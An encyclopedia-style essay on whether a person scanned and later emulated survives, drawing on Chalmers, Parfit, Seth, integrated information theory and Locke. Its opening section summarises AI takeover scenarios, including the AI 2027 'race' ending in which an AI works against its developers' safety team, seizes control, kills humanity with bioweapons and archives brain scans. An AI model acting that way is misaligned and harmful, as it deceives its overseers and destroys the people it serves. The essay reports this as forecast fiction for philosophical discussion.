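# Whether being scanned and later simulated counts as personal survival

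## The scenario and the questions it raises

Mind uploading is the proposed transfer of a person's mind from a brain to a computer. In the usual version, a machine records the structure of the brain in fine detail, and a computer runs a model built from the recording. Nobody has done this to a human. Philosophers disagree about whether the person would survive, or would die and leave a copy behind. Their disagreement is part of a much older dispute about personal identity, over what makes somebody at one time the same person as somebody at another. In these discussions, the people uploaded are usually volunteers who hope to live longer or think faster. Some recent writing about artificial intelligence (AI) describes a grimmer scenario, in which an AI seizes power, kills people and keeps recordings of their brains.

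*AI 2027*, a narrative forecast published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, has two endings. In the "race" ending, an American company keeps using an AI that its own safety researchers suspect of working against them. The American and Chinese AIs later strike a bargain, embodied in a system called Consensus-1, which runs most of the economy by 2030. In mid-2030 it decides that the remaining humans are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons that spread quietly, then triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the rest. Robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival". By 2035 the scans sit in a memory bank with the genomes of animals and plants, and little else remains of the human era. No one runs a scan before the story ends. The human-like creatures in its last pages, who sit in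 offices and approve of everything they see, are a new breed engineered by the AI, not revived people.

Kokotajlo and colleagues comment on the scans in one footnote, where they write, "Arguably this means only a few people actually died. Arguably." They give no argument either way, and the remark seems inconsistent with the closing words of the same ending, in which civilization has a glorious future "but not with us".

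Kokotajlo and colleagues present the scenario as one of many possible futures, compare their task to predicting the course of a third world war, and warn that their uncertainty grows substantially for events after 2026. In November 2025 they added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, with median estimates somewhat later. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, questions the killing in a reply (*My response to AI 2027*, 2025). He argues that cleaner air, fast testing and stronger immune defences could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of 10 to 20, and that a high probability of even partial failure would strongly deter an AI from attacking. He also points out that mind uploading is available by 2029 in the scenario, and suggests that people could therefore move into robot bodies, with backups streaming to a second robot on Mars. That would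 protect someone only if a person can survive as an upload, a claim the footnote qualifies with "arguably".

Scanning also comes up in other discussions of AI takeover. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, argues that an AI that cared about humans only slightly might still keep them around, because doing so would take so few resources. He guesses that preserving the Earth would take probably less than a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually reach, and keeping people only as uploads perhaps a trillionth, though he calls the whole topic very speculative. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replying as So8res, considers whether an AI might instead make backups of people to sell to aliens. He doubts it would, and expects that most versions would include a step most people would call death. But he concedes that the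 traditional concept of death "gets dodgy" here. A buyer might receive several copies of the same person, start the first one billions of years later, or distort the mind before restoring it.

### Scans, emulations and simulations

A scan is a static file that describes one person's brain in enough detail, in principle, to rebuild how it works. An emulation is a process in which a computer uses the scan to calculate, moment by moment, what that brain would do next, accurately enough that the emulation thinks and acts as the person would. The upload is the being, if there is one, that exists while the emulation runs. A store of scans is an archive, whether or not anyone ever runs them, and the race ending leaves an archive but no uploads.

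*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps from brain to emulation for the animals that researchers study now. Technicians chemically preserve a dead brain, cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick and image each one, usually with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from section to section, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a wiring diagram, which as of September 2025 researchers had completed for adult fruit flies but not for any mammal. A wiring diagram alone is not enough to run an emulation, because electron microscopy captures little about the molecules that set the strength of a connection or the excitability of a cell, and nobody can yet reliably work out how neurons behave from structure alone. Researchers therefore also want recordings of the same brain at work while the animal is alive. Robots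 that scan corpses would have no such recordings unless somebody had made them before death. The philosophical problem arises only once the scan is good enough, and the scenario assumes that the AI can make such a scan.

Zanichelli and colleagues also distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the inner causal workings of a brain, from a simulation, which only matches its outputs. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary, which may imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one, whereas an emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. Outside technical work, "simulation" often means any running model of a person, from a faithful emulation to something compressed or edited. This wider sense is more useful for takeover scenarios because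 it does not assume that whoever runs the file has reproduced the person faithfully.

### Kinds of uploading

The philosopher David Chalmers sorts the possibilities into six kinds in *Mind Uploading* (2014). Much of the later discussion relies on this essay.

| Kind | What happens |
|---|---|
| Destructive | The process destroys the original brain, for example by freezing it and recording it layer by layer |
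| Nondestructive | The original brain comes through intact |
| Gradual | Artificial parts replace the brain bit by bit |
| Instant | Scanning and activation happen together |
| Delayed | Someone scans the brain now and activates the scan later |
| Reconstructive | Someone rebuilds the mind from records, such as brain scans, videos, writings and other people's testimony |

Several labels can apply to a single case, because some concern what happens to the brain, some concern the timing, and one concerns the source of the information.

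If a person is scanned by force during a takeover and simulated long afterwards, the uploading is delayed. It is also destructive if the scan kills them. The race ending is slightly different because the weapons kill most of the victims before any robot reaches them. The closest case in Chalmers's essay is uploading from a brain preserved by cryonics after death, and he cautions that death may already have erased much of the information. An AI with good enough imaging could instead scan people without harming them, which would make the uploading nondestructive whether or not it killed them later. For anyone the robots missed, it might also try reconstruction from records. Chalmers sees little difference between reconstructive and ordinary delayed uploading when the records include detailed brain scans.

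Gradual uploading does not fit the scenario. In the version Chalmers describes, a tiny device attaches itself to each neuron, learns to imitate it and then replaces it, while the rest of the brain carries on as before. The person can stay awake throughout. Chalmers considers this the safest form of uploading and is reasonably confident that people would survive it. He is much less sure about destructive uploading and would hesitate before undergoing it. The victims of a takeover would therefore get a kind of uploading that a leading and fairly sympathetic philosopher has real doubts about.

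### Two senses of "the same"

Even if the emulation is flawless and the upload has every memory and habit of the person who was scanned, it can seem unclear whether the upload is "the same person", partly because the phrase has two meanings. Parfit distinguishes them in *The Unimportance of Identity* with the example of two white billiard balls. The balls may be qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but they are not numerically identical, because they are two things and not one. If we paint one of them red, it is no longer qualitatively identical to its earlier self, but it is still numerically the same ball.

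Numerical and qualitative identity are easy to confuse when we talk about people. Parfit notes that someone may expect to be a different person after marrying, but that does not make marriage a kind of death. When people ask whether they will survive something, they are asking about numerical identity. Chalmers makes the same point with an imaginary molecule-for-molecule twin. If someone kills Chalmers and spares the twin, Chalmers is dead. A perfect match between an upload and the original therefore establishes qualitative identity but leaves numerical identity open. Those who believe that people survive uploading need some further link between the original and the upload, and the main theories of personal identity differ over what that link could be.

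### Four questions

Chalmers splits the question "Did the people in the archive survive?" into whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the person who was scanned. Two other questions need to be kept separate from these.

1. Is the upload conscious?
2. Is it the original?
3. Does it matter whether it is?
4. Is the outcome good for anyone?

An upload is conscious if it has experiences. Biological theorists hold that only living tissue can have them, while functionalists hold that any material can if it has the right causal organisation. If the upload has no experiences, then in Chalmers's view the original person arguably no longer exists, even though the upload talks exactly as she would have.

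Whether a conscious upload is the same person as the original is a question about persistence through time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity*, this is one of several problems of personal identity, and the one that has received the most attention in recent decades. Some philosophers think a person persists only if the same body or brain does. Others require continuity of memory and character, and a few appeal to a soul. A functionalist about consciousness can accept any of these views, so establishing what an upload experiences does not establish whether it is the original person.

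Most people take it for granted that their own continued existence is what they care about when they fear death, so it may seem strange to ask whether identity matters. Parfit calls this assumption natural and is famous for rejecting it. In this debate, "what matters" means whatever relation to a future being gives a person reason for self-interested concern about that being, the sort of concern people have about their own pain next week. If that relation can hold without numerical identity, someone could accept that the upload will not be her and still have reason to care, for her own sake, about what happens to it.

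Another question is how good the life after the scan would be. A person might survive a scan and wake to misery, and Redwood Research's notes allow for fates other than death that are as bad or worse. If the upload is instead somebody new, its life might be good without benefiting the person who died.

People who are mainly interested in something else tend to conflate these questions. Greenblatt, who is estimating how many people a takeover would kill, counts an upload made without consent as a death if the person would not be fine with it on reflection, even if they would object only to how they are treated afterwards. This is a reasonable way to count harm, but as an account of death it has an odd result. Two people could go through the same scan and emulation, and one would count as dead and the other as alive because they felt differently about it. The footnote in *AI 2027* moves from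 the existence of scans to the suggestion that few people died. For that to follow, it seems that at least someone would have to run the scans, the uploads would have to be conscious, and they would have to be the people who were scanned.

### The case of Ana

An example helps keep these questions apart. Ana is 40. An AI that has taken power scans her brain without her consent, and the scanning kills her. The file stays in an archive for 200 years without alteration or decay. Someone then runs it once, as an accurate emulation with a virtual body and surroundings. The upload remembers Ana's childhood and the arrival of the robots. It has her temper and her unfinished plans, and it believes that it is Ana and that no time has passed.

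Her case is simpler than the race ending. The machine records a living brain, so nothing is lost between death and scanning, and the file is complete. The scenario assumes this so that engineering problems don't decide whether she survives.

Some philosophers distrust such examples because they think the concept of a person grew up around ordinary facts, such as one body per life, and may not apply once those facts are gone. Parfit grants that it may not apply, but he thinks the cases are worth considering because they reveal what people already believe about their own existence, and those beliefs may be wrong in everyday life as well. Waiting until the technology exists and then asking the upload would not help. Parfit observes that any exact replica of him would believe that it was him, so its belief could not show that it was right. Likewise, the upload's sincere belief that it is Ana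 could not show that it is.

The physical facts are settled. Ana's body is dead, and none of its matter went into the computer. The upload has her memories and character because her brain had them and the scan saved them in a file, which sat unused for two centuries. The open questions are what follows from these facts and how much depends on each of them. The answer might change if someone ran the file twice, or ran it the morning after the scan, or if part of it were missing, or if the AI softened her temper before starting it. It might also matter whether Ana had agreed to the scan beforehand, or had walked away from it unharmed.

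## Whether the simulation would be conscious

Suppose someone runs Ana's file. The emulation talks about her childhood, asks what happened to the robots and loses its temper when she would have, but it experiences nothing. Most people would say Ana has not survived. Chalmers doubts that she would exist at all, and says that at best she would have "a sort of zombified existence".

The capacity for experience matters here, not constant experience. Ana had no experiences in dreamless sleep, but nobody thinks she died every night, because she could wake up and have experiences again. The same reasoning doesn't apply to an emulation that can never have an experience.

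A defender of a psychological theory of identity might object that Ana can survive without consciousness. Such theories tie survival to memory, character and intention, and a philosopher can define all of these without mentioning experience. On one such definition, the emulation remembers the robots' arrival if it holds information that the event caused and can use that information when it talks and plans. The emulation meets this definition, and it has Ana's temper in the sense that it reacts as she did. This view is consistent, but it makes survival worth very little. An unconscious Ana could not enjoy her second life or suffer in it, so it is hard to see why the living Ana should have hoped for it or dreaded it. Other psychological theorists would reject the definition, because remembering one's childhood normally includes some experience of recalling it. Whichever of them is right about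 the word "survival", Ana's self-interested reasons to care about the file seem to depend on whether the emulation would be conscious.

### Replacing a brain piece by piece

Hauskeller (2012) points out in *My Brain, My Mind, and I* that anyone who expects an upload to have a mind has to assume some form of functionalism, the view that causal organisation matters and material does not. The philosopher Ned Block argued that, if this view is right, the population of China as a whole should have a mind if everyone followed instructions for responding to signals and together they reproduced the relations between the elements of a brain. Hauskeller thinks this implication looks absurd but does not refute functionalism, since nobody has tried the experiment.

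Chalmers accepts functionalism, or something close to it. He admits that we have no idea how silicon could produce consciousness, but we have no idea how neurons do it either, and he knows of no principled difference between them that would explain why only neurons could. He then offers an argument based on gradual uploading, in which surgeons replace a person's brain one part at a time with artificial parts that respond to every input exactly as the old ones did. A computer outside the skull could do the work of the new parts and exchange signals with the rest of the brain by radio. Because the new parts affect their neighbours just as the old ones did, the person behaves as before and continues to say that she is conscious. By the time nothing biological is left, her consciousness must have disappeared suddenly, faded out or stayed.

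Chalmers considers sudden disappearance the least plausible. If consciousness vanished when the surgeons replaced one part, they could go back and replace that part in ten smaller pieces. Consciousness would then either fade over several steps or vanish at one of them, in which case they could divide that piece again. Someone who insists on sudden disappearance must eventually say that replacing a single neuron, or a fragment of one, made the difference between a rich mental life and none.

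If consciousness fades instead, at some stage the person must still be conscious but have lost much of her experience. Perhaps she sees only in black and white. She still sorts red tomatoes from green ones and describes their colours, because her behaviour has not changed, and she apparently believes that her vision is normal. Chalmers finds it hard to accept that a conscious person who is functioning properly could be so wrong about her own experience.

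He concludes that consciousness most likely stays throughout. A related argument, in which control of a person switches back and forth between the brain and its artificial duplicate, persuades him that the experiences would also be the same. He calls consciousness an "organizational invariant", meaning that any two systems with the same pattern of causal organisation have the same conscious states. Ana's brain was scanned all at once, but that makes no difference to this conclusion, which concerns what a system organised like her brain would experience, however it came about. (The route may matter a great deal when philosophers use gradual replacement as an argument about identity.)

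Critics have objected to each step. The case against sudden disappearance assumes that a tiny change cannot end consciousness, but it might. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, the conscious part of a system is whichever set of elements scores highest on a certain measure. A small change could in principle give a different set the highest score.

Block objects to the treatment of fading, as the neuroscientist Anil Seth reports in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). If consciousness does depend on biological material, then of course it will be affected as that material is lost, and dismissing this as implausible begs the question. The person also need not notice, since experience can change without the person experiencing the change. This seems right as far as it goes. Chalmers has stipulated that the person's behaviour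 stays fixed, so her failure to report a loss is not evidence that she has lost nothing. Still, her situation is stranger than ordinary inattention, because she could stare at a tomato, think hard about its colour and still be wrong about her own experience.

Other critics doubt that the replacement parts could exist. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that neurons affect one another through metabolism, electromagnetic fields and very fine timing, so a brain with silicon parts would work differently inside and eventually behave differently. Rosa Cao gives the example of nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that passes freely through cell membranes. A silicon neuron would have to detect it at an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons also appear to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging chemicals building up, which makes it hard to separate their signalling from what they do to stay alive.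 Seth, who collects these examples, thinks we learn little about the actual world by imagining that someone has overcome all these obstacles.

These are mainly reasons to doubt that anyone could make Ana's emulation. Her case assumes that someone has made it and that it thinks and acts as she would. If nitric oxide affects what she does, the program has to include it. The disagreement is then about whether a computer that calculates all this would be conscious or would only describe a conscious brain.

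### Simulating a brain and duplicating one

John Searle gave the best-known argument that the simulation would only describe a mind. In a 1980 paper, he imagined himself in a room, using a rule book to answer Chinese messages with Chinese characters. His answers are perfect, yet he understands no Chinese, so he concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding. He also considered a program that copies the firing of every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is close to Ana's case. He argued that this program would not understand Chinese either, because it reproduces the pattern of firing but not the causal powers by which a brain produces a mind. Duplicating the brain, rather than just simulating it, would require a machine with equivalent powers, though Searle did not think it had to contain neurons.

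Massimo Pigliucci replied to Chalmers in a "counter-analysis" published in the same 2014 volume. Pigliucci, who trained as a biologist, has often compared consciousness to photosynthesis. A computer can model every reaction in a leaf without producing any sugar, and by the same reasoning it may be able to simulate a brain without producing consciousness.

Comparisons like the one with photosynthesis assume that consciousness, like sugar and wetness, requires particular materials. Chalmers agrees that a simulated rainstorm is not wet, but he adds that a simulated computer really is a computer, because anything with the right organisation is one. Calculation does not require particular materials, and the comparison with photosynthesis does not show that consciousness differs from calculation in this respect.

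Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, try to specify what a simulation would need in order to be conscious. In the weakest case, a machine simulates a brain only because an observer reads its numbers as voltages and synapses. A machine implements a computation if its physical states correspond to the steps of the computation, and would still do so if the inputs were different. Kanai and Ma also require what they call intrinsic realisation. The states must be real causal divisions in the machine rather than groupings chosen by an observer, so that disturbing one of them changes what the machine does next in the appropriate way. Duplication goes further and copies the relevant physical make-up as well.

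Kanai and Ma conclude that if consciousness depends on a system's internal causal and computational organisation, then anything that realises this organisation is conscious in the same way, even if people call it a simulation. Anyone who disagrees therefore has to say what the simulation lacks. Kanai and Ma do not say that every simulation qualifies, or that any present computer does. It is not obvious that Ana's emulation would qualify. We know that it behaves as she would and follows the workings of her brain, but to apply this test someone would have to examine how the machine's own states affect one another.

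### Whether consciousness requires life

Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. On this view, a simulation would not be conscious because it is not alive. Searle used the same label for a somewhat different claim, that conscious states are higher-level properties of neurobiological states.

Seth begins with the theory that brains perceive by predicting their sensory signals and correcting the errors. Many of these predictions concern the inside of the body and mainly serve to keep things such as blood pressure within the limits that life requires. He thinks that emotions and moods are how this regulation feels from the inside. The regulation extends down to single cells, including neurons, which constantly rebuild themselves and maintain their own boundaries. A computer does not maintain itself in this way, and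 its software can move to another machine and run exactly as before. Seth sees no such clean division in a neuron between the process and the material that carries it out.

He also borrows an argument about energy. Digital computers can run the same program on different hardware only because they continually correct small physical errors, which takes a lot of energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably do not work this way. If they compute at all, their computations may be "mortal", meaning inseparable from the particular tissue that performs them.

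On this view, Ana's upload would almost certainly not be conscious. Her virtual body might have a heartbeat, but the computer would not need it to keep running. Adding detail to the model would not help, because Seth thinks simulating a process is guaranteed to produce consciousness only if computation is sufficient for consciousness, which he doubts. He allows that a machine could be conscious if it were alive in some relevant sense, even if it were not made of carbon.

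Seth says that his case is not watertight, and one gap in it matters for Ana. He distinguishes the claim that we can understand human consciousness only in light of our nature as living things from the stronger claim that consciousness depends on living material. The evidence about emotion and bodily regulation supports the first claim fairly well. But even if the needs of a living body shaped human experience, some possible experiences might not require one. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner adds that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. If so, a machine could have them without being alive.

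Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) take a harder line in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. They imagine an AI that begs not to be switched off and a premature baby who needs the same power socket. They would unplug the AI, which they regard as at best a mimic. They hold that experience is fundamental, rather than produced by matter as is usually assumed, and that a living, self-maintaining body is what an individual subject looks like from outside. Someone who does not share this metaphysics has little reason to accept their conclusion. They also define consciousness as the underlying condition of being a living subject, which they say is present even in dreamless sleep, rather than as felt experience. If a machine had felt experiences without this condition, they would want another word for them. But if Ana's upload could be in pain, it would hurt just as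 much whatever word we used.

### Integrated information theory on computers

Integrated information theory gives a different reason for pessimism, unrelated to life. Its proponents start from what they consider the essential features of every experience, such as being unified and definite, and work out what a physical system would need to have them. They conclude that it needs causal power over itself, meaning that its present state as a whole must constrain its past and future states in a way that its separate parts do not. To measure this, they find the cut through the system that loses the least of this causal power, and call the amount lost φs. If some cut loses nothing, φs is zero and there is no single conscious entity. A set of elements with a maximum φs is called a complex. A further quantity, Φ, adds up the complex's internal causal structure and gives its amount of consciousness.

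*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies these measures to a very small computer, and *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory* (Marshall, Findlay and colleagues, 2025) describes the example in some detail. The computer simulates a network of four units, each either on or off, that together form a single complex with a high Φ for such a small system. The computer itself has 117 units. Some hold the network's current state, others store the rules for getting from one state to the next, and a clock controls the updates. The computer takes eight updates to calculate one step of the network, but it reproduces the network's sequence of states exactly for as long as it runs.

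The computer as a whole has a φs of zero and breaks up into 24 small complexes, each with a Φ of 6 or less. When the researchers programmed it to simulate a network with different internal wiring, the simulated network's causal structure changed substantially, but the computer's hardly changed. Grouping the computer's components into larger units did not change these results. They argue that making the computer bigger would not either, because a larger machine of the same design would still pass everything through the same kind of bottleneck. Findlay and colleagues infer that a digital computer could simulate our behaviour, possibly even by simulating our neurons, without replicating our experience.

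If they are right, a perfect emulation of Ana on an ordinary computer would have no single subject, not even a dimly conscious one. There would only be small pieces of circuitry with next to no experience, none of which would remember her childhood. Running the same file on neuromorphic hardware, whose physical connections are more like those of a brain, might have a different result. Marshall and colleagues leave that possibility open and propose to study it. Ana's survival could then depend on which machine ran the file 200 years after her death, although the emulation would say the same things on either.

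This conclusion is only as reliable as the theory, which is highly controversial. Its supporters point out that it explains why the cerebellum, which has more neurons than the cortex, seems to contribute little to experience, and why people lose consciousness during some seizures even though the brain is very active. It also led to a clinical measure that distinguishes conscious from unconscious patients by the complexity of the brain's response to a magnetic pulse. But all of this is evidence about brains, and other theories can accommodate much of it. The conclusion about computers requires the much stronger claim that an experience is identical to a causal structure. Calculating Φ is also feasible only for very small systems. The usual examples have three to six units, because the work grows exponentially with size (Albantakis 2025, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness*).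 Nobody has calculated Φ for a human brain or an emulation of one.

Integrated information theory also faces an objection from Chalmers's argument about gradual replacement. Suppose that surgeons replace Ana's neurons one at a time with radio links to an ordinary computer. Her behaviour never changes, but if the theory is correct, she is no longer conscious by the end. Her consciousness must have vanished suddenly or faded without her saying so. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) uses variations on this scenario to press the objection. Defenders of the theory can reply that behaviour is not a good guide to consciousness. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022) notes that a network in which signals travel only forwards can reproduce the behaviour of one with loops, yet has zero integrated information. If the neurons were instead replaced by chips wired together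 in the same way, the theory's defenders might agree with Chalmers that Ana stayed conscious. They would still disagree with him about whether she would be conscious as a program on a general-purpose computer, which is what her emulation would normally be.

### Whether evidence could decide the matter

Hauskeller calls this an empirical question and suggests that we would have to build an emulation to find out. But an emulation's claim to be conscious wouldn't settle the question, because everyone already agrees that it would make that claim, as Ana would have.

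*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) turns this difficulty into a general dilemma. Researchers test a theory of consciousness by comparing its predictions with what people report. Suppose they replace the person with a system that works differently inside but gives identical reports. If the theory predicts a different experience, its prediction no longer matches the reports. If it must predict the same experience whatever is inside, it merely restates the reports and explains nothing. Critics first used this dilemma against integrated information theory, and the paper extends it to functionalist theories. Neither side can therefore easily show by experiment whether Ana's upload would be conscious.

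Experts who have answered surveys lean towards the functionalists. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 how likely it is that a computer system could, in principle, have subjective experience. Among the 66 who replied, the median answer was 90 per cent, the mean was 86.4 per cent, and the most common answer was 100 per cent. Respondents also considered brain simulations the type of system most likely to support experience.

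Caviola and Saad recruited respondents through digital minds research groups, academic networks, AI research and policy organisations and professional contacts, and also approached people who had published on consciousness and AI welfare, so the sample was not random. It included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research or policy, 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics, seven professional forecasters, and four people who claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably overrepresented. The question was also broad. A supporter of integrated information theory might give a high estimate with unusual hardware in mind, and still expect that running Ana's file on an ordinary computer would not produce consciousness.

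### Predicting Ana without running her brain

An AI might predict what Ana would have said without emulating her. It could train a language model on her messages, or study the scan to find shortcuts for predicting her answers. Seth notes that people are already promoting avatars of dead relatives built from personal data. A good enough predictor could output "I'm Ana, I'm awake and I'm frightened" without calculating anything like the activity of her brain.

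Chalmers's argument does not support the idea that Ana would be conscious in such a system, because it applies to a duplicate that preserves the organisation of the brain part by part, while a predictor only has to match the output. Kanai and Ma discuss an extreme case, a table that lists the correct response to every possible history of inputs. The table would answer every question as Ana would, but by looking up an entry, with nothing inside that corresponded to remembering or making up her mind. In earlier work, Kanai and Ma defined functional states by inputs and outputs alone, which made the table equivalent to a brain. They now consider that definition incomplete and require the internal mechanisms to match as well.

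The predictor might itself be conscious. An actor who works out what Hamlet would say has experiences, but they are the actor's, and Hamlet does not come into existence. Similarly, an AI might think carefully about how Ana would react to bad news without anyone receiving the news.

What the simulated Ana says would be poor evidence for or against her being conscious. Eric Schwitzgebel's *AI and Consciousness* discusses what he calls the mimicry argument. If designers build a system to reproduce the outward signs of consciousness, its design explains why it shows those signs, so we lose our usual reason for inferring that it has experiences. This applies to a predictor trained on Ana's messages, but less clearly to an emulation, which says it is frightened because it is running a copy of the process that would have made Ana say so.

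In practice, there may be no sharp line between predicting what Ana would say and emulating her brain. The AI might need very little detail to guess her answer to a simple question, but to predict her side of a year-long argument, it might have to calculate so much of her brain's activity that it was running an emulation. Someone who saw only the transcript could not tell which the AI had done.

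## Survival as continuity of memory and character

Even if Ana's upload is conscious, it may not be Ana. One theory that gives her a good chance of surviving is the psychological view, which holds that people persist through continuity of memory and character rather than through any particular body. The upload has Ana's memories and temper, but supporters of the view disagree about how these must be carried over for a person to survive. Whether Ana survives depends on which of them is right.

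### Memory and its critics

Locke gave the classic statement of this view in "Of Identity and Diversity", a chapter he added to *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. He distinguished a human animal, which he called a "man", from a person. A man stays the same man while one life continues in an organised body, even as the body's particles change. A person is a thinking being that can, through consciousness, "consider itself as itself" at different times. Locke concluded that a person goes back exactly as far as their consciousness of past thoughts and actions. A change in the substance that does the thinking no more makes someone a different person than a change of clothes does. In the chapter's best-known passage, the soul of a prince enters a cobbler's body and brings the prince's consciousness of his past life with it. Locke thought everyone would see that the resulting person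 was the prince. On his account, Ana the person might have survived even though the human animal is certainly dead.

In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), the theologian Butler called it a "wonderful Mistake" to think that personal identity consists in consciousness of that identity. He thought it self-evident that such consciousness presupposes the identity. The objection is usually developed from the fact that people can remember only their own experiences. Ana's upload remembers her childhood only if it is Ana; otherwise it only seems to remember it. We would need to know who the upload was before we could say whether it remembered anything, so its memories could not be what made it Ana.

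Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, answers Butler with a wider concept, quasi-memory. Someone has an accurate quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember having it, somebody did have it, and her apparent memory depends on that experience in the right causal way. In his example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain. Jane has never been to Italy, but she now seems to remember lightning striking a bell tower in Venice. Paul did see this, so Jane should conclude that she is quasi-remembering his experience. She has not become Paul, because a few copied memories are not enough. But the concept lets us say that Ana's upload quasi-remembers her childhood without first deciding whether the upload is Ana. The further claim that thousands of such links make the upload Ana may be wrong, but it is not circular.

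Reid, in *Essays on the Intellectual Powers of Man*, raised a different problem in 1785. A boy is beaten for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy flag, and he still remembers the beating. As an old general he remembers capturing the flag but has completely forgotten the beating. By Locke's test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, so the general must be the boy. But the general does not remember the beating, so by the same test he is not the boy. *Reid on Memory and Personal Identity* explains that the contradiction arises because the theory makes memory both sufficient and necessary for being the same person. Identity is transitive, so if A is B and B is C, then A is C, but remembering is not transitive.

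Reid also complained that nobody has the same consciousness at two moments, only consciousness of the same kind. If identity consisted in consciousness, he wrote, we would only be the same kind of person from one moment to the next. This resembles a common worry about uploads, that one could match a person exactly and still not be that person. Modern defenders of the psychological view try to answer it by requiring a causal link as well as a resemblance. A stranger who had all of Ana's memories by coincidence would resemble her perfectly, but nothing in the stranger's mind would have come from hers.

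### Parfit's definitions

Modern versions of the view repair Locke's test by using chains of memories and by counting other links besides memory. An intention connects a person to the later act that carries it out, and a belief, desire or trait of character connects her to herself for as long as she keeps it. Parfit builds his account from three definitions:

- **Psychological connectedness** is the holding of particular direct psychological connections. There can be thousands of these between a person today and a person yesterday, or only one.
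- **Strong connectedness** holds when there are enough direct connections. There are enough if the number over any day is at least half the number that hold, over every day, in the lives of nearly every actual person.
- **Psychological continuity** is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

Suppose that nearly everyone has at least 1,000 direct connections from one day to the next. Then 500 would be enough for a strong connection. The old general may have only a dozen connections to the boy, so the two are not strongly connected. But the general is strongly connected to himself the day before, and so on back to the orchard, which makes him continuous with the boy. Continuity defined in this way is transitive, so Reid's contradiction disappears.

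Under Parfit's Psychological Criterion, a person today is the same person as someone in the past if and only if the two are psychologically continuous, this continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched, meaning no second person is continuous with the earlier one in the same way. He adds that personal identity just consists in facts of this sort.

Ana's upload easily satisfies the requirement of continuity. When it first wakes, it has about as many connections of memory and character to Ana's last waking moment as an ordinary person has to the moment before falling asleep. It also satisfies the rule against branching, since someone runs the file only once. Running it twice would create a serious problem for the theory. The remaining requirement concerns what causes the continuity.

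### Three versions of the right cause

Parfit describes three versions of the criterion, which differ only in the cause they require. If the upload is conscious, they have the following results for Ana.

| Version | Cause required | Is the upload Ana? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | The normal cause | No, because the normal cause includes the continued existence of her brain |
| Wide | Any reliable cause | Yes, if scanning and emulation reliably preserve her psychology |
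| Widest | Any cause | Yes |

The narrow version uses words such as "remember" in their ordinary sense. Parfit gives the example of a climber who is knocked unconscious in a fall. Just before the fall, his companion shouts something, and later tells him what it was. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. He did hear it, but this is not a real memory, because people never remember the last few moments before such a blow. He has the impression only because his companion told him.

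This example shows that the cause of an apparent memory matters, but not that the cause has to be the normal one. The fall left the climber with no lasting memory of the shout, and his impression of it came from the story he heard afterwards. Ana did form memories of her childhood in the normal way, and the scanner copied the traces they left in her brain. So it seems reasonable to reject the climber's apparent memory and still accept the upload's. The example is a bigger problem for the widest version, which allows any cause. On that version, an AI could apparently give an upload some of Ana's memories by watching surveillance footage of her and writing them in.

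The wide version avoids both results, and some recent defenders of uploading reach a similar verdict. Taveira (2025), in *From Carbon to Silicon*, imagines a fatally injured patient who must choose between a brain scan that would let a supercomputer control a new body and a dangerous transplant of the brain itself. Taveira recommends the scan because it would preserve functional and psychological continuity, which is what identity consists in on this account. On the narrow version, only the transplant could save the patient.

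Parfit thinks we don't need to choose between the versions, and offers a partial analogy with an artificial eye that sends the optic nerve the same signals as a natural one. What its owner has is as good as seeing, both for finding out what is in front of her and for enjoying the view, even if someone insists that she does not really see because seeing requires the normal cause. Similarly, he suggests, continuity with an abnormal cause may be as good as identity even if it isn't identity. But people value sight largely for what it gives them, and an artificial eye gives them the same things. Someone who fears death may want to go on existing, and may not accept anything else as equally good. The analogy therefore depends on Parfit's separate argument that identity is not what matters. We still have to choose between the versions if the question is whether Ana still exists.

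### The teletransporter

Parfit introduces these ideas with a story about travelling to Mars. A scanner on Earth destroys the traveller's brain and body while recording the exact state of every cell. A radio signal carries the record to Mars, where a machine builds an exactly similar brain and body out of new matter. The traveller loses consciousness and seems to wake a moment later, with that morning's shaving cut still on his lip. Some people think this would just be a very fast way to travel. Others think the traveller would die and somebody exactly like him would wake up on Mars. Sauchelli mentions an intuitive reason for the second view: even if the process is reliable, the traveller and the person on Mars do not share a body or any relevant part of one.

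The person on Mars is made of flesh and blood, so we can ask about identity without first deciding whether computers can be conscious. A biological naturalist like Seth could agree that this person has experiences and still wonder whose they are. People also don't have to believe in souls to think the traveller survives. Parfit points out that someone who thinks every mental event is a physical event in a brain can still accept the wide or widest version. Anyone who accepts either version and thinks emulations are conscious has little reason to treat Ana differently, since she differs from the traveller mainly in the material that now carries her psychology and in how long it was stored.

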